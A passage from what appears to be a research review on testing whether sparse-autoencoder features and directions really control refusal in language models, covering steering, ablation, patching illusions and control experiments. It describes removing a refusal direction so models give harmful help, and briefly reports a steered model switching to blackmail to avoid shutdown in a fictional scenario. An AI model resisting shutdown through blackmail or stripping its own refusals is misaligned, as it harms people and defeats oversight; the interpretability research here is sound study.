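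The size of the intervention needs its own check. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, three random directions and a shuffled-label direction had no effect when the added vector was smaller than a typical activation, but one of the random directions removed some refusals when the vector was larger. Testing several strengths shows whether the effect grows steadily and whether it appears at strengths the feature reaches in normal use. If the feature works only at many times its highest natural strength, the test is weak evidence about ordinary refusals.

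Comparisons between features also need matched strengths. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) argues that an SAE intervention is unconvincing if researchers compare it with another method only at an unmatched default strength. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, one latent reached its full effect at about half the size that a probe's direction needed, so at the smaller size the probe's direction would have looked much weaker than it was.

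Researchers also have to check that the output still makes sense. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a phrase matcher with an independent judge on 160 replies, half of them refusals, from a model steered at different strengths. The two agreed on 78% of replies overall but on only 50% at the highest strength, where the model was repeating itself. That is no better than guessing. Researchers should also generate a new baseline for comparison. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, regenerates its unmodified replies under the same settings as the modified ones.

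Finally, the model should still do well on unrelated tasks. One variant of the method in *EmoRSS* cut Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 21.35% to 1.56%, the lowest rate of any variant. But its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 24.1%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

An unchanged score is less informative than a bad one. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* points out that failing to detect a change in accuracy does not show that accuracy stayed the same, since a small test can miss a drop of several points. Whether a drop appears also depends on the task. Arditi and colleagues found that removing their refusal direction barely changed most models' scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. But scores on TruthfulQA, which covers topics such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, fell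 consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. This suggests that the direction also affects how models handle dubious claims, which a mathematics test would not have shown.

### Raising a feature to produce refusals

Most later work builds on an experiment by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and chose one based on its effects on another 32 of each. When they added this direction to the models' activations, the models began to refuse new harmless instructions from a set of 100. One Gemma model, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

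The researchers tested the direction on instructions they had not used to choose it, so the result is good evidence that raising it causes refusal in these models. It is much weaker evidence that the direction represents refusal, because a harm feature would pass this test as easily as a refusal feature. The reply about yoga is what we would expect if the intervention had made yoga seem dangerous and the model had then refused in its usual way. This is why Zhao and colleagues needed reply inversion to separate the two features. Arditi and colleagues say that their "refusal direction" is a functional name and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

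The wording of induced refusals can suggest what a feature represents. Son and colleagues added their knowledge and safety directions to prompts that models would normally answer. Refusals generally increased, most of all in Llama models. For two prompts they examined closely, the knowledge direction led to more mentions of not knowing, and the safety direction led to more mentions of safety.

Khindkar and Povarova tested whether activating features at strengths closer to normal is enough to cause refusal. They picked 250 SAE latents in Gemma 2 that were more active on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, and another 250 that were more active on questions about the model itself. While the model answered 50 everyday questions, they clamped each group to its average strength on the requests used to select it.

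| Latents clamped | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|
| Harmful-request group | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Self-reference group | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Random group of matched size | 0 of 150 |

With the first group clamped, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". With the second group clamped, it replied that as a language model it could not personally learn or experience things.

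The clean control makes it very unlikely that disturbance alone caused the refusals. The 150 control trials use the same 50 questions with three random groups, so they are less informative than 150 separate questions, but the difference in refusal rates is still clear. The experiment supports the claim that raising these latents to ordinary strengths sometimes causes refusal. The 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rate are about 8% to 29% for the first group and 7% to 26% for the second.

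I would not call either group sufficient to cause refusal without giving the rate, because the model still answered more than four in five questions. The result also comes from 250 latents acting together, so it doesn't show what any one of them does. Of the 15 highest-ranked latents in the harmful-request group, only three had descriptions directly related to harm. The evidence for the self-reference group is even weaker. Clamping it lowered the 0-to-5 compliance score by 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, while clamping the harmful-request group lowered the score by 1.40 (0.30 to 2.60). A reply that a language model can't personally learn Spanish is also closer to stating an inability than to refusing.

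### Lowering a feature to remove refusals

Arditi and colleagues also tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal. Without any intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and a safety classifier marked many of the replies as unsafe. Based on this and the first result, the researchers called the direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal.

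That is a fair summary for plainly worded harmful requests in these models, but it does not hold everywhere. After the direction was removed from the Llama 2 models, how often they gave harmful help depended heavily on the system prompt, so they may have another mechanism for refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) repeated the test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Removing the direction worked less reliably, and scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. Some refusals may therefore have been lost because the model was damaged, not because they depended on the direction.

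Using harmful requests to test whether a feature is necessary for refusal means getting the model to produce harmful help. To avoid this, researchers can collect harmless requests that the model declines, lower the feature's activation and count how many the model now answers. If the refusals depended on the feature, the model should start to help. The outcome is also easier to judge, because a broken model might stop refusing but can't give a useful answer.

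*EmoRSS* tested whether a group of refusal latents causes refusal. Putting an emotional statement in front of ordinary requests raised Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless ones from 6.25% to 22.91%. The researchers measured how the emotional wording had changed the latents, then reversed that change. A reversal of the same size as the original change lowered Qwen's refusals to 17.97%, compared with 21.09% for a random direction. The gap was smaller in Llama, at 18.75% against 19.53%. A stronger reversal lowered refusals to 7.29% in both models. Out of 128 replies to harmless requests, the number that actually answered the question rose from 98 to 112 in Llama and from 110 to 119 in Qwen, so the models were giving more answers and not just wording their refusals differently.

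This supports the claim that the latents contribute to needless refusals of emotional requests. The stronger reversal gave better results, but the comparison with a random direction used the weaker setting, where the advantage was small.

Both models continued to refuse nearly all harmful requests. This is the ideal result for users, but it weakens the case for calling the latents general refusal features. If lowering a feature removes needless refusals but not justified ones, the feature may represent only what triggers the needless ones. *Single Feature Tips the Balance* reports a similar pattern, in which changing a single SAE latent reduced over-refusal while the model stayed safe. To show that a feature is necessary for both kinds of refusal, researchers would have to test harmful requests as well. They can avoid generating harmful text by stopping before the reply and measuring the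 probability of its first word.

### A refusal feature that causes wrong answers

Lowering a refusal feature can change behaviour that doesn't look like refusal. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic study of two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly when they stood alone, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the questions followed a statement that the user meant harm.

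The researchers looked at the attention heads that normally pick out the right option. An attention head scores how well each earlier token matches a later one, then brings forward information from the best matches. Harm features on the earlier tokens and a refusal feature on the later ones together lowered these scores, so the right and wrong options received similar attention. The refusal feature usually fires when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Lowering it brought accuracy back up to 93%, correcting about 58 of the 67 wrong answers.

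The rise in accuracy from 48% to 93% is strong evidence that the wrong answers depended on the feature. The post reports no steering with random features, which would normally be a serious gap, but random damage is unlikely to raise accuracy that much. Steering might still have weakened the effect of the harmful statement through some more general disturbance, and a random control would help to rule that out. The researchers also tested the feature on the same questions they had used to find it, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

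The model was choosing between two answers, not declining, so the result does not show that the feature causes refusals. It also does not show that the model was deliberately choosing the wrong answer. A model that did so reliably would score close to 0%, while 48.1% is about what guessing would give. Guessing also fits the finding that the two options received similar attention. It would be useful to test sufficiency as well, by raising the feature on the plain questions and seeing whether accuracy falls.

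Harm features gave a less clear result. Lowering the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore accuracy, but raising it on the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, in which case lowering one feature would leave most of the signal intact.

### Tracing refusal back to harm

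Researchers can also change one feature and measure another, which shows how refusal comes about inside the model. Yeo and colleagues used this design to ask whether harm features drive refusal features. They first found the features with the most effect on refusal for each of seven categories of harmful request. Features that appeared in every category became the refusal set, with seven in Gemma and ten in Llama. Those specific to some categories became the harm set. The researchers then suppressed the harm set and measured how much of their strength the refusal features lost at the template tokens:

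$$\text{suppression rate} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A$ is the strength of the refusal features. A rate of 0.48 means that they lost 48% of it.

| Model | Features suppressed | Suppression rate of refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
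| Llama | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The results support the claim that these harm features strengthen the refusal features when a request is harmful. They don't show that refusal depends entirely on harm, because about half of the refusal features' strength remained. In Llama, random features produced more than a third of the 0.51 effect, so only part of it is specific to the harm features.

Yeo and colleagues did not use separate requests to select the features, so these figures too are probably somewhat high. The fall in the probability of "I" partly results from the selection, because the researchers chose the features for their effect on that word. The suppression rate is better evidence, but it has a similar problem. Every feature in the harm set was among the ten in its layer closest to the refusal direction. Suppressing such a feature removes a little of the refusal direction, and that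 alone would weaken later refusal features.

The random set does not control for this overlap. Although it was 100 times larger than the harm set, most latents are inactive on any given token, and scaling an inactive latent changes nothing. A better control would use features unrelated to harm that are active on the same requests and equally close to the refusal direction.

Another design lowers refusal and then tries to restore it. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) disabled a selected set of connections inside a model and measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of each of 64 harmful prompts. The log-odds, which are positive when refusal is more likely than not, fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Disabling three matched random sets instead left them between 4.6 and 4.7. The researchers then restored the refusal direction's reading to its normal value with the selected connections still disabled.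 The log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss (95% confidence interval 91% to 98%).

Restoring the reading gives stronger evidence against general damage than a random control does. If disabling the connections had broken the model, correcting one number at each token would not have repaired it. The result shows that these connections affect the start of a refusal almost entirely through this reading. It covers only the connections the researchers selected and a measurement taken before the reply begins. The paper does not claim that all natural refusal operates through a single direction.

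## When detecting refusal and controlling it come apart

How often a feature fires on refusals may not predict whether strengthening it makes the model refuse. The apology feature in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* fired on 97% of refusals, yet greatly increasing its strength produced no apologies. Conversely, researchers can make a model refuse by steering it along a direction whose strength is a poor guide to when the model refuses by itself.

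*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arad and colleagues (2025) divided SAE latents into input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model receives, and output features, which have an effect on the model's output that people can understand. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that Arad and colleagues scored latents for both roles and that latents rarely scored high on both. A search for latents that fire on declined requests will therefore tend to find input features, while a search for latents that induce refusal will tend to find output features, so two research groups could use "the refusal feature" of the same model to mean different latents.

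Goel and colleagues tested how much a feature's strongest passages reveal about its output. They took their ten groups of similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the model's answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 meant that it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the strongest passages, which is only slightly better than guessing, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart, so the strongest passages may be more informative in ordinary cases.

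### Features that detect refusal but do not control it

A feature can fire on nearly every refusal without affecting any of them. In these diagrams, an arrow means that one thing affects another.

| Explanation | Causal diagram | Result of removing the feature |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | feature ← decision to refuse → refusal | No change |
| Unused path | harm → feature → some other output; harm → another feature → refusal | No change on this request |
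| Substitutes | harm → feature → refusal; harm → backup feature → refusal | Little change until the backup goes too |

Latents often fire during a refusal without controlling it, because many other things happen in the model at the same time. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded which latents fired while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused a single request about a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 latents fired on at least two tokens of the reply. The researchers name five that increased refusals when raised. Another of the latents that fired was about Western philosophy, and raising it made the model talk about philosophy whatever the question. Someone who labelled this latent from that one refusal could easily have linked it to refusing.

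Timing rules out some of these candidates. A latent that fires on the word "sorry" after the model has written it cannot have caused that word, though it may affect what comes next.

A feature on an unused path affects the model's output, but not in the case being tested. Goel and colleagues give an example of two features that both fire on the word "green" and look alike by the usual descriptions. When they asked a model for the color of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connects to later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colors. When they asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

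A refusal feature might have no influence on whether a model declines a request but still determine which reason the model gives, or how the model answers a question about whether the request is harmful. A causal test that finds no effect is therefore evidence only about the prompts and outputs in that test.

Goel and colleagues met the same problem with several features related to "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5. They raised each one in a fictional scenario in which the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Only one made the model switch from refusing to blackmailing. It connected to later features that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. The researchers tested only this scenario and call their results preliminary, but the results show how a monitor could track a feature that has the right label but doesn't cause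 the behavior.

Substitutes are harder to find because each can cause a refusal without the others. Suppose a model refuses whenever the combined strength of two features is above 1, and each has a strength of 2 on a harmful request. Removing either feature leaves a total of 2, so the model still refuses. A researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither was necessary, although removing both would end the refusal. Raising either one above 1 on a harmless request would cause a refusal, so both would pass the test for sufficiency.

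*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes work by Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found substitute refusal features that stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed. They call these "hydra" features. Ordinary firing counts would miss them because they don't fire on refusals in normal use.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show how suppressing features together can reveal that they substitute for one another. In the chat model Qwen3-1.7B, they studied three features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed any one of these, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three, it wrote grammatical sentences with placeholders instead of content.

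Suppressing three latents also disturbs the model more than suppressing one, here about 1.9 times as much. The researchers therefore compared the joint intervention with random directions that distorted the activations equally. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 replies with the three latents suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the size of the disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. However, the seven replies come from at most six different prompts, so they are not fully independent. The experiment also concerns coherent writing rather than refusal.

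### Features that control refusal but do not detect it

A successful steering test can mislead in the other direction.

| Explanation | Causal diagram |
|---|---|
| Outside the normal range | strong push → abnormal activations → refusal |
| Direct effect on words | push → higher scores for "I" or "Sorry" → refusal |
| Opposite sign | push against a latent → refusal, while the latent stays silent on natural refusals |

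A strong intervention on a feature can produce activations that never occur in normal use. The matched interventions in the study by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made the activation vectors about one and a half times as long as usual and rotated them by about 50 degrees. Later layers were not trained on such activations, so their response may reveal little about what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

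Strengthening a latent can even suppress the behavior its label describes. One of the Qwen latents fired most strongly on passages in which an AI describes its own limits, so it was labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Without intervention, 87.5% of the model's replies to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. The share was highest near the latent's normal strength and fell to zero when the researchers raised that strength far enough. At half that increase, the model dropped the disclaimers and adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher. In Gemma-2-2B, lowering a similar latent replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we".

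Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label described only one range of the latent's behavior, not what the latent controls. They recommend a "steering grid", in which researchers test a feature alone, together with related features, and against matched random directions, each at several strengths. Researchers usually test one feature at one strength, which is only one of these combinations.

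The evidence for coherent changes of voice is stronger in Gemma than in Qwen, where only a minority of the philosophical replies were fully coherent. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no further coherent switch, because the model's writing had already deteriorated at the strengths where its style changed. Standard checks for repetition and length missed this deterioration in some replies whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

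A push can also act on the words of a refusal without affecting how the model assesses the request. A language model gives every possible next token a score by comparing the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token. If a researcher adds a direction $r$ at strength $\alpha$, and we ignore later layers and the final rescaling, the score of "I" rises relative to that of "Here" by

$$\Delta = \alpha\, r\cdot(u_{\text{I}}-u_{\text{Here}})$$

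where $u_{\text{I}}$ and $u_{\text{Here}}$ are the two tokens' vectors. If the product on the right is 0.8 and the strength is 10, the difference rises by 8, which multiplies the odds of "I" over "Here" by about 3,000. Almost every reply would then begin with "I", whether the request concerned bombs or cakes. Researchers can compare this direct effect with the whole change in the scores to see how much of the push works through later layers.

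Such a feature may still take part in natural refusals, as the last step before the model writes the words. But it will be a poor detector of refusal if other replies open with the same words. The opening-word latent in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* had a causal effect but was a poor detector.

### A latent that steers without ever firing

The clearest case of control without detection comes from a model small enough for the right answers to be known in advance. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 artificial features into eight numbers. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the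 feature's true direction.

In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. Some of these latents matched the true direction almost perfectly, with cosines up to 0.9998, but removing them had no effect because they had no activity to remove.

One cause is the way a network can store two features that rarely occur together. It can place them on the same line, with feature A at +1 and feature B at −1. Suppose a latent points towards +1, so that its strength is

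$$a = \max(0, z)$$

where $z$ is the position on the line. When A is present, $z$ is 1 and the latent fires. When B is present, $z$ is −1 and the latent is silent. The cosine between the latent and B is −1, and if we ignore the sign, that is a perfect match. Subtracting the latent's direction from the activations still moves them towards B, so a researcher could use the latent to produce B without ever being able to detect B with it. Bal found five pairs of this kind, which combined strong and specific steering effects with ablation effects of exactly zero.

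Better training did not remove this problem, because it comes from how the network arranges its features. Most failures in the poorly trained SAE instead occurred because that type of SAE keeps only its few strongest latents on each input, which can exclude the right one.

*EmoRSS* also ignores the sign when it ranks latents by their closeness to a refusal direction, so a compliance latent that points almost exactly away from refusal might rank high even though it is inactive when the model declines. The "compliance, approval" features that Yeo and colleagues found could be of this kind. Such a latent can be useful in an experiment, but it needs a different label from latents for refusal.

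How often this happens in real language models is unclear. Bal tested an SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts and found a close match for only seven. One of the seven matches never fired on its concept, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

### Eleven directions that all lead to refusal

Steering might still identify a concept if only the right direction produced the behavior. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested this by computing directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. The other five cover requests for abilities the model lacks, requests that treat it as a person, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, and harmless requests that it refuses by mistake.

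In Gemma, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and policy formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities and unclear requests formed another. The paper describes the directions as geometrically distinct.

Cosines of about 0.5 show that the directions differ, but they are weak evidence that the directions share a refusal component. Ten of the directions subtract an average taken from the same pool of harmless requests, which can produce a cosine of this size by itself. If the averages for two kinds of refused request and the harmless average are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions both start at the harmless average and meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5. This would happen even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common apart from not being in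 the harmless pool.

The researchers then added each direction to the activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, which they had chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each set.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Incomplete-request direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 92–100% | 93–100% | Included in the ranges |
| Llama | 88–100% | 85–100% | 65% of harmful, 70% of harmless |
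| Qwen | 93–97% | 90–100% | 50% of harmful, 47% of harmless |

Steering along each direction made the models refuse almost everything, except for the direction for incomplete requests, which had no visible effect in Qwen. The paper compares steering along any of these directions to turning a single control knob.

These results overstate how alike the directions are, because differences between them aren't visible when the model refuses almost everything. When the paper tested weaker pushes, the directions for missing abilities and unclear requests took effect somewhat more gradually. But it reports the same trade-off, with refusals of harmless requests rising along with refusals of harmful ones.

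Successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't show which concept the direction represents. A direction computed from requests that treat the model as a person raised refusals about as well as one computed from hate speech. A researcher who had found only one of these directions, and shown only that it caused refusals, could have labeled it "harm", "hate speech", "missing ability" or "refusal".

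The wording of the replies revealed differences between the directions that a count of refusals doesn't capture. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to statements that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Directions from the SORRY-Bench requests produced moral judgements and professional disclaimers, while those from WildGuardMix and XSTest produced replies that emphasised safety, illegality or harm.

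Groups of ten SAE latents, selected for their separation scores, gave a similar result. Raising them increased refusals, while raising random latents had much weaker effects that did not grow steadily with strength. In Llama, the group selected on requests for help with crime made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones. Judged by steering alone, these latents would seem to represent harmlessness, so steering does not reliably show what a feature represents.

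Ablating a direction gave much less uniform results. In Gemma, ten of the 11 directions each undid at most 4% of refusals of harmful requests, and the other undid 14%. The figures ranged from 14% to 39% in Llama and from 1% to 74% in Qwen. Ablating a direction drawn from all the kinds of refusal had a much broader effect in all three models, which the paper takes as evidence of a shared core.

The paper's claims about single directions are stronger than these figures support. On the common set of harmful requests, neither of the two directions from general safety datasets undid even 2% of Gemma's refusals. Yet the paper says that ablating the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, while refusals of unclear or impossible requests persist at rates of 0.3 to 0.5.

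The difference between adding and removing has a simple geometric explanation. Let $r_i$ and $r_j$ be directions of length 1 for two kinds of refusal, with a cosine of $c$. If the activations for one kind lie along $r_j$, ablating $r_i$ leaves a reading along $r_j$ of

$$(r_j - c\,r_i)\cdot r_j = 1-c^2$$

With a cosine of 0.5, ablating $r_i$ leaves 75% of the reading. Adding $r_i$ raises the reading by half the size of the push, and a researcher can always compensate by pushing harder. Ablation can't be strengthened this way, because it can only remove what is there. It is therefore a stricter test of whether a direction matters, but only if no other direction can substitute for the ablated one and the ablation does not damage the model in other ways.

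### Side effects of a refusal feature

A feature that controls refusal may also affect much else. O'Brien and colleagues took the latent in Phi-3 Mini with the strongest effect on refusals, raised it to two different strengths, and compared this steering with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety first.

| | No change | Moderate strength | High strength | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
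| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

At the high strength, refusals rose by 38 percentage points on harmful prompts and 62 on harmless ones. Some of that gap arises because the refusal rate on harmful prompts had less room to rise. Still, the latent did not make the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

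The fall in accuracy is more surprising, because the model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions. It gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU it became much more likely to choose option C. Scores fell in every subject area, including mathematics. The same method cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%.

Raising the refusal latent may reduce accuracy because the model uses that latent for many unrelated tasks, or because holding any latent at a high strength damages the model. O'Brien and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by raising the philosophy latent, which caused even larger losses on some benchmarks. This suggests general damage, but it is only one comparison, and testing randomly chosen latents at matched strengths would be more convincing. Until that is done, the loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the refusal latent has anything to do with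 mathematics, and the refusals themselves may partly result from general damage to the model.

Some side effects of steering can be predicted in advance. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gave 300 latents in each of four language models a small push and measured whether each latent changed next-token scores consistently across contexts and how many later features it disturbed. Statistics such as how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, or which other latents fire with it, predicted these effects better than how often or how strongly the latent fired. But the best predictor differed between models, and the predictions were weaker in Gemma-2-2B. On new text, latents that looked safe to steer were both more consistent and less disruptive in GPT-2, but only less disruptive in Llama-3.1-8B. Finding a refusal feature that steers with few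 side effects in one model is therefore weak evidence that a similar feature will do so in another.

Even removing a feature at its natural strength may have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts where it was active, and compared how the model's next-token scores changed. They used the SAE's reconstruction both with and without the latent, so reconstruction error could not explain the changes. Few latents shifted the scores in a consistent direction when removed.

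The results depended on what the latents did. Hoang and colleagues call a latent "value-like" if it goes with a fixed piece of information, such as which country a city is in, and "pointer-like" if it supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of value-like latents tended to vary in a few related ways, while those of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered, as we would expect if the copied word differs each time.

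Hoang and colleagues did not test refusal. A refusal latent could promote one stock phrase, in which case removing it should change the scores of the same few words every time. It could also help the model state what it is refusing, and then its effect on individual words will depend on whether the request concerned weapons or medicine. In that second case, scattered effects on word scores would not be evidence against the label "refusal", and it would be better to measure whether the model still declines once the latent is removed.

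### Can patching create an illusion?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that activation patching along a single direction can mislead, a result they called an interpretability illusion. This can happen even though patching seems to avoid the problem of unnatural strengths by inserting a value from another run of the same model.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose part of a model produces two numbers. The first is 1 on declined requests and 0 on accepted ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every request, but later layers would make refusal more likely if it ever rose. Neither number causes the model's refusals, which come from somewhere else. Now take the direction that combines the two equally, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

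1. On a declined request, the numbers are (1, 0), and the reading along $v$ is about 0.71.
2. On an accepted request, they are (0, 0), and the reading is 0.
3. Patching the first reading into the accepted request gives $0.71v$, or (0.5, 0.5).

The second number rises from 0 to 0.5, so the model becomes more likely to refuse. Patching the other way changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and makes refusal less likely. The direction also separates declined from accepted requests perfectly, so it passes the firing test as well as both causal tests. Yet it plays no part in the model's natural refusals, because it separates the requests using the first number, which later layers ignore, and patching it affects refusal only through the second number, which never changes without patching.

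Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in language models on two tasks, recalling facts and completing a sentence with the right name. The risk is especially high when researchers train a direction to have the largest possible effect, because training can find combinations like this one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed methods of this kind, disputed the diagnosis, arguing that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion can also cover explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable. Almost any useful direction can be split into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they use, so finding such a split does not by itself discredit a direction. They attributed the practical examples to how the original experiments had trained and evaluated their directions.

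The reply is persuasive about the definition, but the example above is still a problem because the part with the causal effect never varies in normal use. A researcher can check for this by measuring that part separately on declined and accepted requests, without intervening. A researcher can also patch both numbers at once. Copying (1, 0) into the accepted request leaves the second number at 0 and has no effect on refusal, so a direction is suspect if patching it affects refusal more than patching the whole activation it belongs to. This second check is less useful on the full residual stream, which also carries the real cause of the refusal.

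Refusal directions computed by subtracting averages are less prone to this illusion. In the example, the subtraction gives (1, 0) because the second number is the same in both groups. Adding that direction would not change the model's behavior.

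## What counts as adequate validation

The evidence needed to validate a refusal feature depends on what researchers claim about it. If a company only wants an alert when its chat model is about to decline, it can measure how often the alert is right without testing whether the feature causes the refusals. A paper that calls the same feature "the refusal mechanism" claims that it does cause them, and correct alerts alone cannot establish that.

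The table lists six claims about a feature F, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| F accompanies refusal in this test set | F fires more on requests this model declined than on those it accepted, by a wider gap than a search with shuffled labels produces | F fires about equally often on both |
| F predicts refusal on new requests | A similar gap on requests from another source, with the feature and threshold fixed beforehand | The gap closes on the new requests |
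| F tracks refusal rather than harm | F fires more on refused than on accepted requests of the same kind, and about equally on harmful and harmless requests with the same outcome | Among requests with the same outcome, F fires much more on the harmful ones |
| F can produce refusal | Raising F to a strength it reaches naturally causes more coherent refusals than matched controls do | The controls cause as many |
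| F is needed for refusal | Lowering F makes the model answer requests it would have declined, and matched controls do not | The model refuses while F is absent |
| F is how the model ordinarily refuses | All of the above, and F's natural variation accounts for most of the difference between refusing and accepting, with no other route found | F's natural variation accounts for little of that difference |

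The claims are only roughly ordered by strength, because a feature can satisfy a stronger claim and fail a weaker one. Some features make a model refuse when researchers increase their activation but are inactive when the model refuses without intervention, so evidence that F can produce refusal is not evidence that F predicts it.

The claim that refusal needs a feature F is sometimes easy to refute without intervening on the model. If the model declined a prompt even though F stayed at zero on every token, that refusal did not need F. So a feature that fires on 90% of refusals is unnecessary for the other 10%.

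Each claim also covers only the kinds of refusal that researchers tested.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state claims about features in causal terms. They use a hierarchy of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and refusal is their worked example:

- **Association.** Do certain activations go with refusal? If so, refusal is readable from that layer, but the model may not represent refusal there.
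- **Intervention.** Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they affect refusal under the tested conditions, but they may not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not extend to new ways of getting around refusals.
- **Counterfactual.** If the model answered one particular harmful prompt, would different activations have made it refuse? The answer covers only that prompt.

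Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level. To test how well researchers follow this rule, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and rated the method and wording of each. For example, they rated the wording two levels too high when a claim that a model "encodes" something rested on a linear probe. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 41.1% of the claims and two levels for 12.4%.

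"About half" is a rough estimate. Language models did the grading, with some human checks, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings. When the researchers reran that model with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in 41.9% of claims. Agreement among seven models about the strength of the wording also fell short of the researchers' target. The estimate depends heavily on how readers interpret ordinary words. The grading rules put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the paper's own checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The figure falls to 47.0% if claims that looked too strong only because of conventional verbs or the word "the" count as acceptable. The researchers warn against citing their result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

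Their treatment of necessity is less convincing. They class it as counterfactual, because it concerns what the model would have done with this prompt without feature F, and they regard such claims as very hard to establish. That is true in medicine, where a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But a researcher can run a language model on the same prompt with and without F, and if the model always picks the most probable token, nothing else differs at the start. Comparing the runs shows whether F was necessary for that prompt and that way of removing it. It doesn't settle whether the intervention removed only F, or whether a backup feature that took over should count as part of the same mechanism.

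### Testing causes again after rewording

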